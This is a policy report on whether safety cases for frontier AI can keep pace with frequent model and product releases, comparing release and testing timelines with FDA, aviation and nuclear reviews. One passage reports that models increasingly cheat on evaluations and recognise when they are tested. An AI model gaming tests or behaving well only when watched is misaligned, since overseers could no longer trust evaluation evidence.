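# Can Safety Assurance Keep Pace with Frontier AI Releases?

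## What is lifecycle safety assurance, and why does release speed strain it?

Safety assurance is the work of showing, with evidence and argument, that a system is acceptably safe, and keeping that demonstration valid for as long as anyone uses it. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and rail have done this for decades. They usually produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specified use and setting. In recent years, researchers, governments and companies have tried to apply the method to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The "lifecycle" part is harder, because after making the case for release, a developer has to keep making it as the model and the product around it change.

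### The parts of a safety case

A developer who wants to show that a system is safe needs a precise claim about what "safe" means, some evidence, and an argument that links the two. This account comes from *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. The top-level claim, called the assurance claim, specifies the system and conditions it covers, and these details become very important when the system or conditions change.

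Suppose a developer claims that its model, offered through the developer's own servers with the present filters, does not materially help a novice make a biological weapon. A test score alone cannot establish this. The developer has to break the claim into smaller ones and find evidence for each. The sketch below draws on the kinds of evidence listed in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), an early statement of how this method might work for frontier models.

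| Step in the argument | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| These are the stages at which a novice would need help, and this much help would be too much | An analysis of how an attack could happen; consultation with biology and security experts |
| The model gives less help than that | Capability tests; an "uplift study" comparing people who have the model with people who do not |
| The testers got the best out of the model | A record of how they prompted and equipped it; a report from outside testers who tried to make it misbehave |
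| Better prompting and tools will not soon change the answer | A forecast of such gains, with a margin added |

The left column is the argument, which authors can easily skimp on. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), by the York safety assurance researchers Feakins, Habli and Morgan, faults one published AI example for putting evidence directly under a claim of no novel cyberattack risk, with no reasoning in between. The biological equivalent would be to conclude that the model gives novices no help because it fails a written test of laboratory knowledge. That conclusion follows only if the test covers the stages where novices get stuck.

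In a sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the developer must argue that the yearly probability of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million. Tests of a language model cannot establish a probability that small, so the developer would have to rely almost entirely on reasoning. The figure is only an illustration, and Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases to rely on qualitative aims or on proxies such as capability thresholds.

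The example above is an "inability" argument, in which the model is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes three other kinds of argument for more powerful systems. A control argument relies on measures that would stop a capable model from causing a catastrophe. A trustworthiness argument relies on the model behaving well even though it could do harm, and a deference argument relies on the judgement of credible AI advisers. When AISI announced its work on safety cases, in *Safety cases at AISI*, it judged that capability tests were enough for the most severe risks from models of that time. OpenAI's reasoning in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) is already closer to a control argument. During training, the company relies on sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and monitoring because it cannot yet rely fully on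 the model to behave well. This shift makes a safety case harder to maintain, because a control argument depends on filters, monitors and access rules, any of which a developer can change without changing the model.

### System cards and safety frameworks

Developers already publish two kinds of document that a newcomer could mistake for a safety case. A system card accompanies a model and reports its tests, risks and safeguards. A safety framework is a company's standing policy for all its frontier models. METR, an organisation that evaluates such models, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that they set conditions for halting development or deployment and specify when testing happens, typically during training and before and after deployment. A more recent safety framework, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), explains how the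 company's practices line up with Californian and European rules.

In the biological example, the company would use its framework to promise to test every model for this kind of help and add safeguards to any that score above a certain level. It would use the system card to report how one model scored. In a safety case, it would have to argue that the score means the risk is acceptable and that the level was set in the right place. Buhl and colleagues insist that proof that a developer followed its framework is insufficient until somebody has justified the framework. They also think that system cards arguably already contain implicit inability arguments, so turning a careful card into a rudimentary safety case may take fairly little extra work.

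### Who writes, reviews and relies on the argument

Buhl and colleagues describe a scheme in which the developer writes the safety case, a separate team or an outside body reviews it, and someone with the power to refuse, such as a board or a regulator, makes the decision. They conclude from experience in other industries that errors and confirmation bias can badly distort safety cases when the reviewing body is weak.

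AI companies still do most of this assurance work internally. In September 2026 OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", so the company does not claim to have them yet. Several senior managers would review each case and any one could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines.

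Independent evaluators, outside bodies that test a developer's models or examine its safety practices, can contribute evidence or review a whole case. British MPs heard that these evaluators lack guaranteed access, that companies apply different safety thresholds, and that each company judges whether its own systems meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Government institutes also lack guaranteed access. AISI receives models before deployment under voluntary agreements, and Britain's AI minister has confirmed that it is testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. His statement came the month after reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers pending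 an American review. AISI is also not a regulator, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) notes in its summary, which lists the lack of safety evidence before release among ten gaps in the UK's arrangements.

In nuclear power or rail, a regulator must approve the safety case before the operator gets a licence. American state laws on frontier AI have so far regulated developers' policies and conduct, without requiring approval of individual models. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, and Illinois will add annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to the lawyer Jonathan Tam in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Without such approval, customers, downstream developers and governments who rely on a claim that a model is safe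 depend mostly on the judgement of the company that built it.

### Why speed matters

Feakins and colleagues date the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. According to Buhl and colleagues, the approach became more common in energy, petrochemicals and transport after a series of accidents up to the 1980s cast doubt on the older practice of following fixed design rules. They say those rules had given developers little reason to think through the hazards of their own systems. A reactor or a rail network keeps much the same design for years, so its operator has time for a long argument and a long review, and the result still applies for years afterward. Even so, safety engineers revise the case throughout the system's life, from early design to decommissioning, as operation and modifications produce new information.

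Re-assurance means establishing again, after a change, that the assurance claim still holds. Frontier AI developers face this task far more often than reactor operators do, because they replace models every few weeks or months and change the surrounding products even more often.

Suppose the developer in the biological example releases a new model. The analysis of how an attack could happen and the experts' limits probably carry over, but the test scores don't, because they came from the old model. Staff can rerun automated tests quickly, but an uplift study takes longer because it needs human participants. Testers must also learn how to get the best performance from the new model, since prompts that suited the old one may not bring out everything it can do. A reviewer then needs time to read the results and raise objections.

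Suppose the developer loosens a filter or gives the model a new tool without changing the model itself. The old scores are still correct measurements, but the claim may now be false because it covered the model "with its present filters".

Buhl and colleagues anticipated this problem. They want each safety case to specify in advance which changes it covers and which require an update. In their example, the developer includes a margin for one year of better prompting and tooling, plus some further training, and must write a new case once improvements exceed that margin. After release, the developer should track whether the numbers in the case hold up in practice, such as how often the model refuses harmful requests. The developer should also revise the case at regular intervals or in response to events such as the discovery of a new way to bypass the safeguards. These suggestions are sensible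 but do not amount to a procedure. Buhl and colleagues list "when and how developers should update safety cases after deployment" among the questions that still need research, and suggest looking to software and autonomous vehicles for lessons.

That admission is in tension with one of their main arguments for the method, that safety cases are flexible and so remain useful however fast AI develops. A developer can choose whatever tests and arguments suit a new system, but this flexibility doesn't affect how long a particular case stays valid. The method is also unfinished. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at AISI concede that nobody can yet write a "full and correct" safety case for a frontier system.

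Feakins and colleagues argue that most AI safety cases justify a model only at the point of deployment, on the ground that testers found nothing wrong with it. By contrast, an aircraft engine is safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout its development, and testing is one step among many. Their criticism also bears on release speed, although that is not their subject. If they are right, AI developers have chosen the kind of argument that goes out of date fastest, because test results apply only to the model tested. Evidence about how the developer filtered the training data, for example, might also hold for the next model, provided that the developer trains it the same way.

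### Four positions

People who accept that the problem exists disagree about how to solve it. The four main answers overlap, and a company can hold more than one.

Some researchers think that re-assurance can become fast enough. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes a pattern of "continuous recertification", in which the safety argument and its evidence change along with the deployed system. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) points to the ReASSURE method, which identifies the parts of an assurance case that an update affects and uses preassigned cost estimates to decide which evidence to regenerate first. Reusable templates would save further time. But much of this work concerns fairly narrow systems, such as those for driving and medical imaging, whereas the public uses frontier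 models for open-ended tasks. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), which proposes such templates, acknowledges a "fundamental mismatch" between rapid AI change and rigorous documentation, and says success at frontier scale depends on automation and shared standards that do not yet exist.

A more pessimistic view is that the updates will keep arriving on time but become meaningless. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for cases that merely confirm a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues warn that AI safety cases could become paper safety because authors neglect risk management during development. A short release interval would plausibly make this worse, since reviewers with only a few days will find it easier to approve the last case again than to re-examine it.

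Others would slow the releases. Buhl and colleagues hold that nobody should deploy a sufficiently advanced system until there is reasonable confidence in its safety, however long that takes. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its new requirements, including safety cases, slow its model releases, and that it had held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had called for the industry to slow the improvement of capabilities, which is a larger demand than spacing out releases. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed his call, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta replied that companies already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace. Competition is the obvious obstacle. OpenAI says that it paused training to its own disadvantage, without knowing whether its rivals hold to comparable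 standards.

The remaining answer is to attach assurance to something that changes less often than the release, such as a level of capability or the developer itself. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders have proposed that companies prove their safeguards are adequate each time their models are about to cross a set capability threshold. They would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, although OpenAI's own chief scientist acknowledges that its values are hard to compare between laboratories. The American state laws roughly follow the other approach, attaching assurance to the developer. AISI gives some support to considering the organisation as well. Its account of its inability template says a full safety case would include claims about safety culture and staff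 training, and those need not lapse with each new model. But Buhl and colleagues define a safety case by whether the system is safe enough, and explicitly not by the quality of the process behind it. On that definition, a well-run company can still release an unsafe model, and approving the company would not reveal it.

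## How often do frontier AI systems change, and how long are they tested?

How often a frontier AI system changes depends on what counts as a change. A company can launch a new model, update an existing model without renaming it, or change only the prompts, tools and product around it. These happen at very different rates. People who doubt that safety assurance can keep up often say that AI changes every week, but that is true only of product changes.

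### New models

The table below lists general-purpose language models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google launched between August 2025 and November 2026, with the day of the month in brackets. A dagger marks the company's most capable model available to customers at the time. It leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download, and most models specialised for fields such as coding, speech or biology. The table includes one coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, because OpenAI presented it as combining code generation with general-purpose intelligence.

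| Month | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5† (7) | | |
| Sep | | Sonnet 4.5 (29) | |
| Oct | | Haiku 4.5 (15) | |
| Nov | GPT-5.1† | Opus 4.5† (24) | Gemini 3 Pro† (18) |
| Dec | GPT-5.2† (11) | | Gemini 3 Flash (17) |
| Jan 2026 | | | |
| Feb | GPT-5.3-Codex† (5) | Opus 4.6† (5), Sonnet 4.6 (17) | Gemini 3.1 Pro† (19) |
| Mar | GPT-5.3 Instant (3), GPT-5.4† (5), GPT-5.4 mini (18) | | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (3) |
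| Apr | | Opus 4.7† (16) | |
| May | GPT-5.5† (by 28 May) | Opus 4.8† (28) | Gemini 3.5 Flash (19) |
| Jun | | Fable 5† (9), Sonnet 5 (30) | |
| Jul | GPT-5.6 Sol† (9) | Opus 5 (24) | Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite (21) |
| Aug | | | Gemini 3.7 Flash (13) |
| Sep | GPT-6 Astra† (3), GPT-6 Sol and Luna (22), GPT-6.1 Sol (29) | Fable 5.1† (1), Opus 5.5 (22), Sonnet 5.5 (28) | Gemini 3.8 Flash (2) |
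| Oct | GPT-6.1 Terra (26) | Haiku 5.5 (7) | Gemini 4 Argon† (13) |
| Nov | GPT-6.2 Astra† and Sol (about 20) | Fable 5.2† (9) | Gemini 4 Carbon† (10), Gemini 4 Hydrogen (12) |

Most of the dates come from the companies' own records: OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) and index of releases, Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) and *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), and Google's developer changelog (2026). The dates for Google's November launches come from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which copies the companies' release notices. For the remaining OpenAI models, the dates for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 come from 9to5Mac, and the date for GPT-5.2 comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) covers GPT-6 Astra, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms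 retirement date* (2026) covers GPT-6.2. Anthropic sells Fable alongside a restricted version called Mythos, and this report counts the two as one launch because they are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

A company's average release interval is the time between its first and last launches divided by the number of gaps between launches. This calculation works even though the exact dates of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 are missing.

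| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launches | 14 | 15 | 11 |
| Average gap between launches | 36 days | 29 days | 36 days |
| Shortest gap | 2 days | 6 days | 2 days |
| Average gap between top models | about 59 days | 58 days | 119 days |

OpenAI and Anthropic replace their best model about every eight weeks and launch some new model every four or five weeks. Launches sometimes come in bursts, a week apart, when a company sells one generation in several sizes. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna nineteen days after Astra, and *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* explains that the company trained them with similar methods. A reviewer might reasonably treat such a group of launches as one large change and several smaller ones.

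Google's average for top models is based on only three gaps between releases, of 93, 236 and 28 days. During the 236-day gap, Google kept launching cheaper Flash models, and it described one of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash, as its most intelligent model for sustained coding and agent work. Counting that model as a top model would shorten the average. Version names don't reliably show how much a model has changed.

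Discussions of release speed often cite a different figure, the time a model stays at the top of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks. Epoch found that the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. The median leader held it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, whereas GPT-4 had held it for about a year. This figure measures competition across the whole industry, so a company can launch several models without taking the lead, or lose the lead to a rival while releasing nothing. Its closeness to the eight weeks for OpenAI and Anthropic is mostly coincidence.

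The size of each change also matters, because a developer might be able to reuse more of its old safety argument after a small one. The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, or about two points in eight weeks. That is close to the uncertainty in a single score. Epoch's 90% interval for OpenAI's o1, for example, runs from 140.9 to 143.7. But the index averages many skills, so a small overall rise could hide a large jump in a dangerous skill.

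Outside evaluators who work with all three companies face a faster schedule than any one company does. Together, the companies made 40 launches in about 67 weeks, or one every twelve days. Twenty of those were new top models, arriving every three and a half weeks on average. An institute that spent a month on each top model would need to test more than one at a time, even if it ignored the smaller ones.

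### Did the pauses of 2026 slow the releases?

OpenAI paused some of its training in August and September 2026 and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but its launches overall became more frequent. The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which includes the August pause, was 56 days, the average for the company's top models up to then. The next gap, between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, was longer, at about eleven weeks. GPT-6.1 Astra would have launched during that time, so its cancellation probably lengthened the gap.

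OpenAI released smaller models in the meantime. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2, it averaged one launch about every 19 days, compared with every 44 days over the previous year. The busiest month in the table was September 2026, when Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down. It had seven launches, including three by Anthropic.

One long gap is weak evidence of a lasting change. Anthropic took twelve weeks to go from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 and about ten more to reach Fable 5.2, and its earlier gaps between top models ranged from 12 to 73 days. A pause in training could also take months to affect release dates, because the company may have already trained the models it launches next. The record up to November shows that a company can hold back its most capable model without slowing its releases overall, which does little to reduce the work of someone who reviews every release.

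### Updates under the same name

OpenAI's notes list at least four updates to existing ChatGPT models between October 2025 and May 2026. Another followed in October 2026, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which makes roughly one every three months. Most adjusted tone, such as one in March 2026 that reduced teaser phrases at the end of answers. The October 2025 update was a safety change to how GPT-5 Instant responds to people in distress. The October 2026 update changed GPT-6 for free users but not the main GPT-6 on the Plus and Pro plans, so people on different plans used different versions under the same name.

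A change of style can have unintended effects on safety. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it. The company had wanted to improve the length of the model's answers, but its automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags. An assurance team that exempted stylistic updates from review would not have reviewed this update.

Businesses that build on these models also receive changes they did not ask for. Google launched Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026. Since 8 October, eight weeks after the launch, it has automatically sent requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A hospital that tested its software with 3.7 Flash in August would have been switched to a different model that day without changing its own code.

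Retirement limits how long an assurance case for a particular model can be useful. According to TechRadar, OpenAI generally retires models that are "two generations back". The company launched GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and plans to remove it from ChatGPT on 23 December, after five and a half months, so a six-month review begun at launch would finish after the model's removal.

OpenAI also updated its Model Spec, a public document about how its models should act, at least five times between September 2025 and October 2026. A claim that a model "behaves as intended" could need checking again after such a revision, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

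### Changes to the product

Companies change prompts, settings, tools and features far more often, sometimes more than once a week. On its developer platform alone, Anthropic published changes on 15 days in October 2026. OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its product notes, records changes on 10, 12 and 13 November.

Most of these have little to do with safety. Anthropic's October entries include a price cut, new fields for looking up model information and a larger limit on the size of requests. On a rough reading, changes on three of the fifteen days clearly affected what the company's agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) could do, or what restrained them. On 7 October it restricted which web pages its hosted agents could fetch, to reduce the risk of data leaks. On 9 October it let an agent write and start programs that run many other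 agents. On 20 October it gave customers new controls over web access. That suggests about one relevant change every ten days, though this estimate covers only one month at one company.

Developers can give a model new tools well after releasing it. Google added computer use to Gemini 3.5 Flash in June 2026, five weeks after launching the model. In July, Anthropic gave Claude the ability to send email and edit files through Microsoft 365, once an administrator had enabled it. In November, OpenAI began to let ChatGPT pay for purchases that the user authorises. Testing a model's written output before release would cover little of the harm it could do with access to email or a payment card.

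Settings can also change by accident. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasoned at two of its settings because users preferred faster answers. It unintentionally lowered the Extended setting too, and did not restore it until 4 February, 25 days later. An evaluator who had tested the model at Extended in December would have had accurate results for a configuration that customers could not use during those 25 days. The mistake probably made the model weaker, but accidentally making it stronger would be harder to excuse.

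### How long testing takes

Much less is public about how long AI systems are tested than about when they are released, and most of the information on testing time comes from anonymous sources. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* describes an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months, while testers of o3 had only days. *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025) summarises the same report as a fall from months to days, so the two accounts are not independent.

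OpenAI released GPT-4o between those models, in May 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* puts its testing at one week, citing the Washington Post. Members of the safety team felt pressure to rush new tests for catastrophic risks to meet the launch date. One source said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

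By July 2026 the complaint had spread beyond OpenAI. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some outside testers said they were getting far less time before release, in some cases days instead of weeks, and described limits on access and computing power.

These figures are not directly comparable. The week for GPT-4o refers mainly to OpenAI's internal tests for catastrophic risk, while the Axios report is about outside evaluators at several companies. Nobody has published a consistent record of when testers received each model and finished testing it. It is reasonable to conclude that some testers had much less time in 2025 and 2026 than OpenAI spent on GPT-4, but the figures can't establish a rate of decline.

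A company that replaces its best model every eight weeks has time to test each one for several weeks. It could even test each for six months, but it would then have three or more finished models waiting at any moment, and each would be several versions old at launch. No company has much reason to do that alone while its rivals release on a similar schedule. Testers report having only days, but the release interval does not by itself force tests to be that short. Their reports suggest that they receive the model late in the interval, when the launch date is already close.

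### Less time or less testing?

OpenAI's main reply is that automated tests let it do more in less time. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A spokeswoman said the company "didn't cut corners" on GPT-4o, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the team responsible for catastrophic risks agreed that the company had completed all the tests, but called the compressed timetable "just not the best way to do it". Goel reports in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* that Anthropic describes its testing of Fable 5.2 as extensive.

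The argument about automation has some merit, because elapsed time, the number of days between receiving a model and finishing the tests, doesn't measure the depth of testing. Depth depends on how many attacks the testers tried, how much expert work went into them, and whether the testers got the model to perform at its best. A company with enough computers can run thousands of automated conversations in an afternoon, so a week of testing in 2026 could involve more attempts than a month did in 2023. Counts of test runs and hours of expert work would be much better evidence of depth than a number of days.

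But the complaint about o3 was partly about missing tests, which faster automated testing does not replace. OpenAI had committed to testing fine-tuned versions of its models for dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Fine-tuning means training a model further on selected data, in this case to find out what a determined attacker could get from it. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this only for older, less capable models. In its safety report for o3-mini, OpenAI gave a fine-tuned result for GPT-4o and none for newer models. The company answered that no standard requires such fine-tuning and that it documents its methods openly.

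Some tests are also getting longer as models improve. In MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, a model has to rebuild real software from scratch and may work for weeks at a time, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The test needs little human labour, but it would not fit into a testing period of a few days. In a demonstration of Anthropic's Fable 5.2, one engineer set the model to building an operating system, and the job ran around the clock for eight days, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. That is longer than the whole reported testing period for GPT-4o. Testers need at least a week to observe a risk that lies in what a model does over a week of unsupervised work.

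Longer testing does not guarantee more thorough testing either. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly cheat on evaluations and learn to recognise when they are being tested. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, running that test for another month would mostly produce more misleading evidence. Testers would need a better test, which would also take time to design.

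Starting tests earlier would relieve some of the time pressure. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that a badly behaved model can already do harm during training or internal testing, so outside testers should not have to wait until the days before release. But they would then be testing a model that is still changing. A former OpenAI employee criticised the company for testing "checkpoints", meaning intermediate versions, instead of the finished model. OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final versions. That may be true, but it is a safety claim that needs evidence, and the developer would have to check it again for every release.

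## How long do safety reviews take in other industries?

Testers of frontier AI report having days or weeks to evaluate a new model. Regulators of medical devices, drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors usually take several months to several years to review a new product. But the official figures measure different things, and some leave out nearly half of the wait. A new version of an AI model may also be more like a modified product than a new one, and regulators have much faster procedures for modifications.

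### First approvals

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most new medical devices through one of two routes. In a 510(k), the manufacturer argues that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. Higher-risk devices need premarket approval (PMA), which requires the manufacturer to show that the device itself is safe and effective. In the table, an "FDA day" is a calendar day on which the agency has the submission under review.

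| Review | Clock starts | Clock stops | Target | Observed time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) device, US | FDA receives an acceptable submission | FDA decision | 95% within 90 FDA days | Average 144 calendar days; median between 101 and 158 |
| PMA device, US | FDA receives an application complete enough to file | FDA decision | 90% within 180 FDA days, or 320 with an outside panel | Average 320 calendar days without a panel; median between 236 and 327 |
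| New drug, standard, US | 60 days after submission | FDA decision | 90% within 10 months | FDA met the target |
| New drug, priority, US | 60 days after submission | FDA decision | 90% within 6 months | FDA met the target |
| Large airliner, US | Company applies | Regulator issues certificate | None, but the application expires after 5 years unless extended | Boeing 737 MAX: about 5 years |
| Reactor design, US | Regulator accepts the application | Final safety evaluation | 42 months for NuScale's first design | NuScale: about 41 months |
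| Reactor design, UK | Regulators begin assessment | Regulators accept the design | No legal limit | UK HPR1000: about 5 years |

The device figures come from two FDA reports, the *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026) and the *Performance Report to Congress Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. The figures cover submissions from fiscal year 2024, which ended in September 2024. The FDA publishes percentiles but no median, so the table gives the 40th and 60th percentiles, and the median lies between them. The aircraft and reactor times are individual cases and may not be typical.

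The average review times for more recent device submissions are misleadingly low. 510(k)s that arrived in fiscal 2026 have averaged 87 days so far, but 1,450 of the 2,454 accepted submissions were still waiting for a decision at the end of June. Quick reviews finish first, which pulls the average down. The 2024 submissions are a fairer sample because nearly all of them have a decision.

The FDA's targets are much shorter than the total wait because the FDA stops counting days while the company answers its questions. The average 510(k) submitted in 2024 spent 75 days with the agency and 69 with the manufacturer. The FDA met its 90-day target for these submissions but missed the 124-day target for average total time, which it shares with manufacturers. PMAs without a panel averaged 171 days with the agency and 149 with the manufacturer.

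The FDA's *PMA Review Process* says the agency can end its 180-day review with a letter that calls the device "not approvable", after which the company may amend its application and continue. This may partly explain why the investment firm BTIG's estimate is much higher than the FDA's average of 320 days. BTIG found that original PMAs took about 599 days on average to reach approval in the first half of 2026, MedTech Dive reports. The FDA's average covers all decisions, including refusals, and includes some major changes to existing devices.

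The targets for drug reviews also understate the time from submission. In its agreement with the drug industry, the FDA promises to act on 90% of standard applications for new drugs within ten months of the "filing date", which is 60 days after submission. The full period is about twelve months, or eight for a priority application. The FDA met all ten of its review targets for fiscal 2024, according to its *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2025*. But it approved only 68% of standard applications and 76% of priority ones in the first round of review. The rest needed at least one more round or never reached the market.

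Nuclear reviews take several years. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted NuScale's application in March 2017 and finished its safety evaluation in August 2020. The formal rule certifying the design took until January 2023. In Britain, the assessment of the UK HPR1000, a Chinese design, ran from January 2017 to February 2022. Future American reviews may be shorter, because an executive order of May 2025 required the commission to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months.

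### Changes to an approved product

A company with an approved product can usually change it through a shorter review. For devices with premarket approval, the FDA sorts changes by their size and type:

- A manufacturer that changes only how it makes the device can send a 30-day notice. If the FDA finds the notice inadequate, the manufacturer needs a 135-day supplement, according to the FDA's *PMA Approvals*.
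- A minor change to the design, software or labelling can go through a "real-time" supplement, which the agency and the company review together in a meeting or similar forum. The target is 90 FDA days.
- A significant change to the components, design or software has a target of 180 FDA days.
- A significant change that also needs substantial clinical data has the same targets as a new device.

The 510(k) route has a faster version, the Special 510(k), for manufacturers that modify their own devices. The Special 510(k) has a target of 30 days, according to an unofficial guide, rapath's *MDUFA Performance Goals & Timelines*. The FDA accepts a change through this route only if the change needs no new performance data or if well-established methods exist for testing it.

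Aviation has an even lighter procedure for minor changes. Under US rules, a change to an aircraft is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability or other characteristics that affect airworthiness. A company can make such a change using a method the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts, before sending the agency any supporting data.

The FDA handles many submissions through these procedures. In fiscal 2025 it received 274 real-time supplements and, by its count at the end of that year, 213 supplements for significant changes. By comparison, it received 88 applications for new high-risk devices or for changes that needed substantial clinical data. Reviewers of high-risk devices therefore spend much of their time on products they have seen before, as reviewers of AI models would.

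But a modification can still fail review or take years to get through it. Of the 271 real-time supplements from 2025 that the FDA decided, it found 20 (about 7%) not approvable, although all of them proposed supposedly minor changes. The 737 MAX was a modification of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its review took about as long as the UK's assessment of an entire reactor design, but still failed to catch the danger in a new flight-control function that contributed to two crashes, which killed 346 people.

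The 180-day review probably suits a new frontier model better than the procedure for minor changes, because the developer has retrained or replaced the system's main component. If the safety case also depended on a new uplift study with human participants, the nearest equivalent would be the review for changes that need clinical data. A new system prompt looks more like a minor change, though the o4-mini update that OpenAI withdrew in June 2025 suggests that developers can misjudge which changes are minor.

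### Cars: no approval before sale

US carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards and then sell them without waiting for a regulator's approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can test vehicles already on sale, investigate defects and order recalls. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it within five working days and fix it free of charge.

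This removes the delay before release but can leave a long one afterwards. The agency opened an investigation into Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, in August 2021. Tesla recalled about two million vehicles in December 2023, 28 months later. The cars could download the fix quickly as a software update, and most of the delay came from establishing that there was a defect and what to do about it. One case can't show how long investigations usually take, but it shows that this kind of regulation can be slow even when the fix is a software update.

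Carmakers also certify against detailed federal standards for brakes, crash protection and other features, and many of these standards specify the test procedure. Frontier AI developers have no comparable set of standards. If they certified their own models today, each would largely choose what to certify.

### How many AI releases fit into one review?

OpenAI and Anthropic each launch a new top model about every 58 days. Dividing a review time in days by 58 gives the number of top models either company would launch during that review at its present rate.

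| Review | Length | Top-model intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Special 510(k) | 30 days (target) | 0.5 |
| Minor change to a PMA device | 90 FDA days (target) | 1.6 |
| 510(k) | 144 days (observed average) | 2.5 |
| Significant change to a PMA device | 180 FDA days (target) | 3.1 |
| Priority drug | 8 months from submission (target) | 4.2 |
| PMA without a panel | 320 days (observed average) | 5.5 |
| Standard drug | 12 months from submission (target) | 6.3 |
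| NuScale reactor | 41 months (one case) | about 22 |
| UK HPR1000 reactor | 5 years (one case) | about 32 |

The rows that use FDA days are minimums, because they exclude time spent waiting for the company. Google's top models have arrived about half as often, so its numbers would be about half as large. The problem is worse for product changes that affect what AI agents can do. If these arrive about every ten days, as they did at Anthropic in October 2026, about three would arrive during even a 30-day review.

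Only the 30-day procedure fits within the gap between top models. Longer reviews are still possible because a regulator can work on several products at once. The FDA received 3,966 510(k)s in fiscal 2025, each of which took several months to review, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together launch about 31 models a year. Under a 144-day review, each company could keep launching at its present rate, but every model would arrive about five months later than it does now.

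Overlapping reviews would also make modifications harder to assess. A manufacturer files a supplement to ask the FDA to approve a change to a device the agency has already approved. If AI models went through a similar process, with a review taking 180 days and a new model arriving every 58, the developer would finish three more models before the regulator had decided on the first. Reviewers would then have to compare each new model with an approved one several versions older, or with a recent one that might still be rejected. Device manufacturers can face this problem too, but a company that releases every eight weeks would face it with every release.

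### Why the comparison is loose

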